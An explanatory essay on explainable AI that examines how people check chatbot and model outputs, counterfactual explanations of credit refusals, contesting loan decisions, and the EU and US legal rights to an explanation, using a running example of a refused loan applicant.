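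Even experts who can check an answer don't always do so. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 researchers who used AI said they cited papers it suggested without reading them. Of 30 peer reviewers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. Many of these people had seen invented references before.

A link can also mislead someone who never opens it. Kim and colleagues found that links alone made people more confident in their answers, and some participants said the mere presence of sources made the AI more credible. Yet *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, points out that users can struggle to identify or inspect even a real source.

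The obvious remedy is to make the answer quicker to check. *When Should I Trust This?* cites evidence that people engage more with sources when the supporting material appears beside the claim, for instance under a button. For the woman with the two medicines, the exact sentence from the leaflet would be more useful than a link to the leaflet's first page, provided that the software copies the sentence directly rather than having the language model write it from memory.

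### Contradictions in the answer

A user can sometimes check an answer by looking for contradictions in its explanation. Of the 12 explanations of wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

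Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed. But in all three cases, the explanation contained facts that refuted the answer, and most people still accepted the answer. Software that highlighted such conflicts might help, as the colour change did in the mazes. It would not help with wrong answers that had consistent explanations, which were more common.

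Asking the chatbot to think again is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them retry the questions with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong. People changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19. Those who opened sources had more success. In 11 cases, someone answered correctly even though ChatGPT was wrong, and in 7 of those they had checked a source.

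### Confidence, opposing arguments and answering first

An AI can state how likely it is to be right instead of giving reasons, and this takes only a moment to read. Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of their own in which adding information about uncertainty to the prediction improved people's decisions.

But the user can't check the number itself, so its value depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the puzzle-solving model often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave students a useful hint. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the logic questions, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answer.

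A program can also use the AI's confidence to choose between the AI's answer and the person's. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the puzzle answers would have been if a program had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice was much more probable than its second, and kept the student's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers applied this rule to answers they had already collected, so the figure needs confirmation with new participants. The difference suggests that people may not make the best use of good probabilities even when they see them.

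Another proposal is to give arguments for and against several answers without recommending any of them. Fok and Weld say that this may keep people from fixating on the AI's first suggestion but takes more effort. But two fluent arguments may not help a user work out the right answer any more than one would. If a chatbot gave the woman one pharmacological argument that her medicines are safe together and another that they are not, she would know there was reason for concern but not which argument was right. Opposing arguments are most useful when each points to evidence she can look up.

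Designers can also make people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by asking them to answer first or making them wait for the AI's answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that it reduced overreliance but also made people follow correct predictions less. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so companies that compete on customer satisfaction have little reason to adopt them.

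Committing to an answer does not make people better at telling when the AI is wrong. In the first puzzle experiment, students who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but only 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. Students who keep their own answer avoid the AI's mistakes but also reject its correct answers. A doctor who writes down her own reading first may resist a bad suggestion, but she still needs a way to decide between her reading and the AI's.

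### When checking costs as much as doing the task

Checking an AI's answer saves no time if it takes as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains many disappointing results in earlier research. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and checking the AI's estimate for each ingredient was about as hard as making their own estimate. Under those conditions, it is reasonable either to trust the AI or to ignore it.

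A failed check also doesn't tell the user which exit is right. If the route crosses a wall, she knows the route is wrong, but the suggested exit may still be correct. A valid route may not be enough either if she needs the exit with the shortest route, because one line through the maze can't show that there isn't a shorter one. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest route to every exit would help. She could then compare their lengths, but she would still have to trust that each was the shortest route to its exit.

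Users sometimes know too little to check an output. Fok and Weld draw on psychological research into groups, which found that people can adopt a colleague's correct solution only if they know enough to recognise it. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a lack of expertise seemed to be the main reason that people did not check a chatbot's answers. The woman with the two medicines cannot check the paragraph of pharmacology, but her pharmacist may be able to. A good explanation for her could therefore include the names and doses of the medicines and the source of the claim, so that she can pass it on.

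Other outputs are predictions that nobody can check in time. No fact in Ana's file can show whether she will repay her loan. Her officer can check what went into the prediction, but the bank has to test the model against past loans.

Fok and Weld's argument therefore holds in a weaker form. It explains why drawn routes and step-by-step logic have helped while feature scores and persuasive stories mostly have not. But giving people a way to check is not enough. In the experiment that provided links, most people never opened one, and many who did still went wrong. Explanations can also help in other ways. The estate agents who studied plots of how a model generally worked learned when to leave a valuation to it, without checking any of its answers. This doesn't contradict Fok and Weld, who limit their claim to explanations of single outputs, but a bank that followed only their advice might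 overlook the benefits of training.

A checkable explanation for the loan officer would only need to identify the missed payment and link to its record, including the date, the amount and any correspondence about a mistake. She could check it in perhaps a minute. The bank could test the feature by planting errors in practice files and counting how many its officers catch.

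## Counterfactual explanations and challenging a decision

Ana's loan officer can look up the missed payment in the file, but Ana gets only the refusal and whatever explanation comes with it. She may want that explanation to find out how to get a loan next time, or to show that the bank was wrong to refuse her.

Researchers have mostly offered people affected by AI decisions counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes them as the standard approach in machine learning research. They are easy to follow, since people learn to reason about how the past might have gone differently sometime between the ages of five and twelve. A bank can also produce them with little effort, without looking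 inside its model.

### Finding the smallest change

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A program searches for an altered application, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the applicant needs, such as a risk of 40%. The first term is large when f(x′) misses that target. The second is the distance between the two applications, so it penalises big changes. The number λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the real application, and the program raises λ until the output is near enough to the target.

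In Ana's case, there are few changes to search through. A higher income would have cut her risk to 30% and a clean payment record to 20%, so the bank would have approved her with either. If each changed fact counts as one step, these two counterfactuals are equally good, and changing both is worse because it takes two steps. Yet in the Shapley values for the same refusal, her missed payment counted for 30 points and her income for only 20. Shapley values divide up her risk, whereas a counterfactual depends only on whether her risk is within the bank's limit.

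Counterfactuals can also reveal causes that mask one another. For example, a loan applicant might have both a recent bankruptcy and an unpaid tax bill, either of which is enough for a refusal. The smallest change that gets her the loan removes both, so the explanation has to mention both.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

Most applicants have more than one route to approval, and the choice of distance measure determines which one the explanation presents. Suppose a model puts a woman's risk at 60%, and each extra $1,000 of income lowers it by 1 percentage point while each $1,000 less debt lowers it by 2. She could reach 40% by earning $20,000 more or owing $10,000 less.

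In dollars, the change in debt is smaller. But Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, which makes it possible to compare features with different units. If incomes typically differ from the median by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, the results are:

| Change that brings the risk to 40% | Size in dollars | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
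| Earn more | 20,000 | 1 |
| Owe less | 10,000 | 2 |

The program would recommend that she earn $20,000 more, although paying off $10,000 might be far easier for her, because the formula doesn't account for how hard a change is for a particular person.

The number of candidates also grows quickly. With 60 yes-or-no features, there are 36,050 ways to change three or fewer. Many of these might bring approval, but the applicant will see only one or a few, and somebody at the bank decides how the program picks them. A bank that wanted to avoid questions about its records could tell Ana only about her income. The statement would be true, but she would never learn that her file contained a missed payment, or that the bank had recorded it by mistake.

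Some changes are impossible, such as becoming younger or going back to pay a bill on time. Developers can restrict the search to features that people can change. Huang and Grote report that this problem, called actionability, is central to the technical research. They also cite Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, who argue that people need a varied set of suggestions because they differ in how much time and money they can spend.

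These restrictions make counterfactuals better as advice but worse as evidence. A program that considers only changeable features would never produce the explanation "If you had been a man, you would have got the loan." That explanation wouldn't help a woman plan her next application, but it would be very useful to her lawyer in challenging the decision.

### Recourse and contesting

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a different decision, while contesting means showing that the decision was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish the two by what the applicant believes. Suppose Ana is refused a loan. She seeks recourse if she accepts that she would probably not have repaid it and wants to become someone who gets a loan and repays it. She contests the refusal if she thinks she would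 have repaid the loan.

Huang and Grote instead distinguish recourse from contesting by time, with recourse aimed at a future decision and contesting at undoing a past one. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ if, for example, Ana believes the refusal was wrong and still wants to know what would get her a loan next month.

The case for recourse is that people can plan their lives only if they can predict how institutions will treat them. For that, the advice they get has to stay true. If the bank retrains its model before Ana returns, a change that would have been enough in March may not be enough in September. Following the advice should also make her more likely to repay. Asking for higher credit limits may raise a borrower's rating, as Lipton pointed out, but it doesn't make the borrower more able to repay.

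Offering recourse to someone who should be contesting the decision can harm them. Suppose Ana's record wrongly shows a missed payment, and the bank tells her only that a higher income would have got her the loan. She might take a second job to make up for the error instead of having it corrected.

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information that is a sufficient basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish this from justifying the use of the model in general, which is a job for developers and the bank. An applicant who contests a decision has to find the error herself, so it matters a great deal whether the explanation she receives could help her find one.

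### What an odd explanation proves

Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people contest decisions. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the fullest account of how explanations might do this comes from the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who argue that people can compare an explanation with their own intuitions. For example, if LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, she would suspect that the model is wrong, because she would expect the opposite.

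Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea mathematically, using two standards for a correct decision. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. The bank can't know this in advance, so it sets a limit on risk. A refusal is epistemically incorrect if the true risk for people with the same facts as the applicant is within that limit. If the bank's table dates from a recession and the true risk for people like Ana is now 35%, refusing her is epistemically incorrect, even if she would have defaulted.

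They then generously assumed that the applicant's intuition is right and asked what follows when an explanation conflicts with it. In all three cases they studied, the conflict proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

Using a counterfactual to challenge a decision relies on the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. Suppose the bank refuses a man who earns $30,000, and his counterfactual shows that it would have approved him at $30,100. If these two applications deserve the same answer, one of the bank's answers must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show whether it is the refusal or the approval.

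With LIME, the intuition is about direction, for example that a larger loan should never lower the risk. Suppose the model estimates a 62% risk for a loan of $10,000 and 61% for $11,000, while the true risks are 62% and 63%. The second estimate is wrong, but both true risks are well above 40%, so the model makes the right decision in both cases. Even this weak conclusion requires LIME's simple model to fit well enough that its average squared error is smaller than the variation it attributes to loan size.

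The researchers who developed LIME also developed the last method, Anchors. An anchor is a rule that nearly always determines the model's decision in similar cases. For example, the model might refuse 95% of similar applicants who have an unstable job history. An applicant might think that a very high salary guarantees approval. If more than 5% of similar applicants have both that salary and an unstable job history, the model must refuse at least one person whom her rule would approve.

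This third result depends on whether the applicant's rule allows exceptions. If a very high salary guaranteed that approval was correct, her refusal would already contradict the rule, and she wouldn't need an anchor to prove it. In practice, large debts can outweigh a high salary, so the bank will say that her case is an exception.

The other intuitions have exceptions too, and when an intuition is mistaken, the conflict with it proves nothing. A bank may properly refuse a 17-year-old and lend to an otherwise identical 18-year-old, because only the adult can sign a binding contract. An exceptionally high income may come from irregular self-employment, which can raise the risk of default.

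Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so a bank has no reason to reverse a refusal just because an applicant has found an error near her own case. Freiesleben and colleagues examined only three pairs of methods and intuitions, but they expect the same to hold for others. Explanations still have a modest use. Any error in Ana's own case is also an error near it, so an odd explanation can help her decide where to start looking. An ordinary explanation may help her even more. If it lists as missed a payment that she knows she made on time, she can recognize the mistake without a theory about how lending models should behave.

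### Equally good models that disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself. One comes from training other models. Some of the choices developers make when they build a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices would have produced a different model with about the same accuracy. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

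Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process and varies only these choices. Few past borrowers had both a low income and a missed payment, so the models disagree about Ana. Thirty put her risk at about 35% and would approve her, and 70 put it at about 60% and would refuse her. If approval is correct, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, 30 are. Either way, a model drawn at random had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. In general:

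chance of an epistemically incorrect decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

A single model that disagrees is very weak evidence. If only one of the 100 had put Ana at 35%, the minimum would be 1%. Someone determined to help her could also keep training models until one approved her. The bank should therefore draw the models at random, without using the applicant's data to choose them.

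The figure is only a minimum, because all 100 models might agree and still be wrong if they learned from the same recession. Small samples also tend to understate disagreement. If the bank trained only three models, there would be about a one in three chance of all three refusing Ana, which would make the case look settled.

Models can disagree for different reasons. If their estimates range from 38% to 42%, Ana is a borderline case by every model's estimate. If they range from 10% to 80%, the bank has too little information about people like her to make a reliable estimate.

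Freiesleben and colleagues argue that such evidence can make a decision indefensible by the bank's own standards, because the bank has no grounds for preferring its model to the others. That seems right when the models split evenly, since the arbitrary choices then decided Ana's case much as a coin toss would. It is less convincing when they split 70 to 30. The minimum describes the process that produced the bank's model, and if refusing Ana is correct, that model was one of the 70 that got her right. A 30% minimum is a good reason to review her case by hand, but it does not show that she should be approved.

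### Wrong data

Ana's best evidence is that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake. With the correct record, the bank's model gives her a risk of 20%, well within the limit. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that the bank could reject this argument only by doubting the model it relies on.

A file can contain mistakes like this because, for example, an applicant has changed jobs, a credit history lists the same debt twice, or a court judgment belongs to someone else with the same name. If the bank had wrongly recorded Ana's income as low, correcting it would get her the loan even if the missed payment was real. But correcting a mistake doesn't always change the decision. If a correction lowered an applicant's risk only from 60% to 55%, the bank would have a reason to fix the file but not to change its decision.

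To make this argument, an applicant has to see the data the bank used and find out what the model would do with the right data. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people query the model with a limited number of alternative inputs. Huang and Grote propose a very similar "multi-shot" approach to counterfactuals. They consider the usual counterfactuals inefficient for finding mistakes in the data. A program that searches for the smallest change will include a wrong entry only if altering it is one of the smallest changes that would change the decision.

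Unless the bank first tells Ana that her file contains a missed payment, she won't think to ask what would happen without it. With 60 features and ten queries, she could easily use all ten on correct entries. If she could have only one of the two rights, a copy of her data would be more useful.

Banks have reasons to resist letting applicants query a model repeatedly. The queries can expose how the model works, which may be a trade secret, and some applicants would use them to find a misleading way to present themselves. Limiting the number of queries reduces these risks. Banks could also require proof of any corrected fact before changing a decision.

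### Decisive facts left out

An applicant may also have information that the model never considered. Suppose Ana's record is accurate, but she has savings that would cover two years of repayments, and the bank's model has no feature for savings. The refusal could be correct in general for people with a low income and a missed payment, but wrong for the much smaller group who also have large savings. If only 15% of that group default, the bank should lend to her. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information overruling evidence. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating, and she produces her drafts and handwritten notes.

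They defend it with the principle that a decision should rest on all the available evidence, and prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more wrong decisions on average than one with less. The proof counts every mistake equally, so it strictly applies only if the bank's limit is 50%. A limit of 40% implies that the bank considers a default one and a half times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. With mistakes weighted this way, extra information is guaranteed to lower their total harm, but not their number.

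The guarantee applies when the bank knows how much the new fact should change its estimate. Banks often don't know this, because they have no records of how borrowers with such savings behaved. Ana would then have to argue that her savings make enough difference, and the bank would have to judge her argument. Applicants will also tend to submit only facts that help them. An officer who takes every new document at face value will approve too many people, so reviews need staff with the time and authority to ask questions.

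Even so, this is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a refusal was wrong in the fullest sense. There will always be applicants whom no evidence could have helped, such as one who later wins the lottery and repays everything.

Ana can't use any of the three kinds of evidence to challenge the bank's rules. She could accept that her file is accurate and the model is well calibrated, and still think it unjust that being poor counts against her. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside because other researchers already study them. An applicant with this complaint needs to know the rules, and she can't learn them from any one counterfactual.

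### The moral right to an explanation

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave the best-known argument for a moral right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). It starts from what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her own interests to institutions that have power over her. Ana exercises it when she plans how to qualify for a loan, and again when she tells the bank it made a mistake. Vredenburgh argues that people have a serious interest in this ability, particularly where they can't avoid the institution. Opaque decisions threaten it, because nobody can plan around a rule or object to its misuse without knowing what it is. People therefore need explanations of the rules and of how the institution applied them, and she thinks the burden of providing these is tolerable. An interest this serious is enough to justify a right when others can protect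 it without too great a burden.

Huang and Grote sort her critics into several groups. Some, including Taylor, and Karlan and Kugelberg, object that the right would require more openness than people expect from businesses, public bodies or even good science, and so would hold algorithms to a higher standard than the human decisions they replace. This objection has some force if the right requires a full account of a model, but very little if it requires the bank to tell Ana which facts it used.

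A second objection is that the available explanations fall short of what the argument requires. Taylor argues that they can miss the facts that made the difference. Grote and Paulo argue that interpreting them takes both statistical skill and knowledge of the field, a combination most people lack. Huang and Grote think counterfactuals partly avoid both criticisms, because they are easy to understand and can, under certain conditions, identify what made the difference. But they doubt that counterfactuals in their usual form give people enough to demand that a decision be revoked.

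Others accept the right but think self-advocacy is the wrong basis for it, or an incomplete one. If the right exists only to help people argue their case, it is unclear what a bank owes someone who is too ill to argue or has no prospect of changing the outcome. Fleisher's view that refused applicants are owed the real reasons would cover these people too.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that explanations are necessary. A copy of Ana's file and a review by someone with the power to reverse the decision might help her more than any explanation of the model. A defender can reply that the file and the review are themselves explanations in a broad sense, the sense Freiesleben and colleagues use when they interpret European law. This broad sense makes the right to an explanation easier to defend, but a bank would no longer satisfy it by sending applicants a chart of Shapley values.

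### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When Article 22 permits such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid these duties by having an officer sign the refusal.

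On 27 February 2025, the court explained what meaningful information requires in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If the company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

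The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. On the evidence above, such a statement could be intelligible and accurate and still give the customer no grounds for reversing the decision. But the word "actually" helps her, because the bank's letter about changes of address would fail this test, however convincing Ana found it.

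Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to each of their three kinds of evidence. The argument is fairly persuasive for wrong data and missing facts, because the regulation lets people see and correct their data and express their point of view. It is more speculative for conflicting models, where it rests partly on a recital (an introductory passage that is not binding by itself) under which companies should use appropriate procedures to minimise errors.

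A newer law fits Ana's situation more closely. Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also express her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision, so she can challenge a mistake she finds. The directive requires member states to apply their national versions of these rules from 20 November 2026.

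The EU's AI Act adds a third right. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right covers decisions that organisations base on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, insists that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026), but the article doesn't mention a review or a reversal.

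Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For a loan applicant, it may therefore add little to the GDPR and the credit directive. It could matter more to someone an employer rejected based on an AI system's output, if a manager really made the final decision.

### Whether the 2026 delay covers Article 86

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

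Article 86 still applies from the act's general starting date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives as 2 August 2026. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Austrian Sozialministerium's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the same date before the amendment.

The right may be hard to use before December 2027 because it applies to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. The amendment doesn't settle whether any system is legally high-risk before those rules apply. A bank could argue that none is. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring.

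The amended Article 111 exempts operators of most high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless a system's design later changes significantly. If courts apply this exemption to Article 86, a bank that keeps its present model could remain outside the article well after 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

### The American duty to give reasons

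The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify a refused applicant within 30 days. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she didn't meet the required score or its internal standards. It must give the principal reasons, and these must describe factors it actually used. The regulation makes no exception for models that are hard to explain.

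If Ana's bank were American, it would have to list her low income and missed payment, and the letter about her changes of address would be unlawful. The list would help her more than a counterfactual about her income, because she would see the missed payment and could object. If the entry came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would also entitle her to a free copy of the report and let her dispute the mistake. Regulation B doesn't require the bank to say how much each factor counted, what would have changed the decision, or whether an equally good model would have approved her.

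A lender whose model uses 60 features has to select the principal reasons, and the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just qualified, or with the average among all applicants. As the Lending Club example showed, the choice of comparison group can determine whether income appears to have mattered. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.
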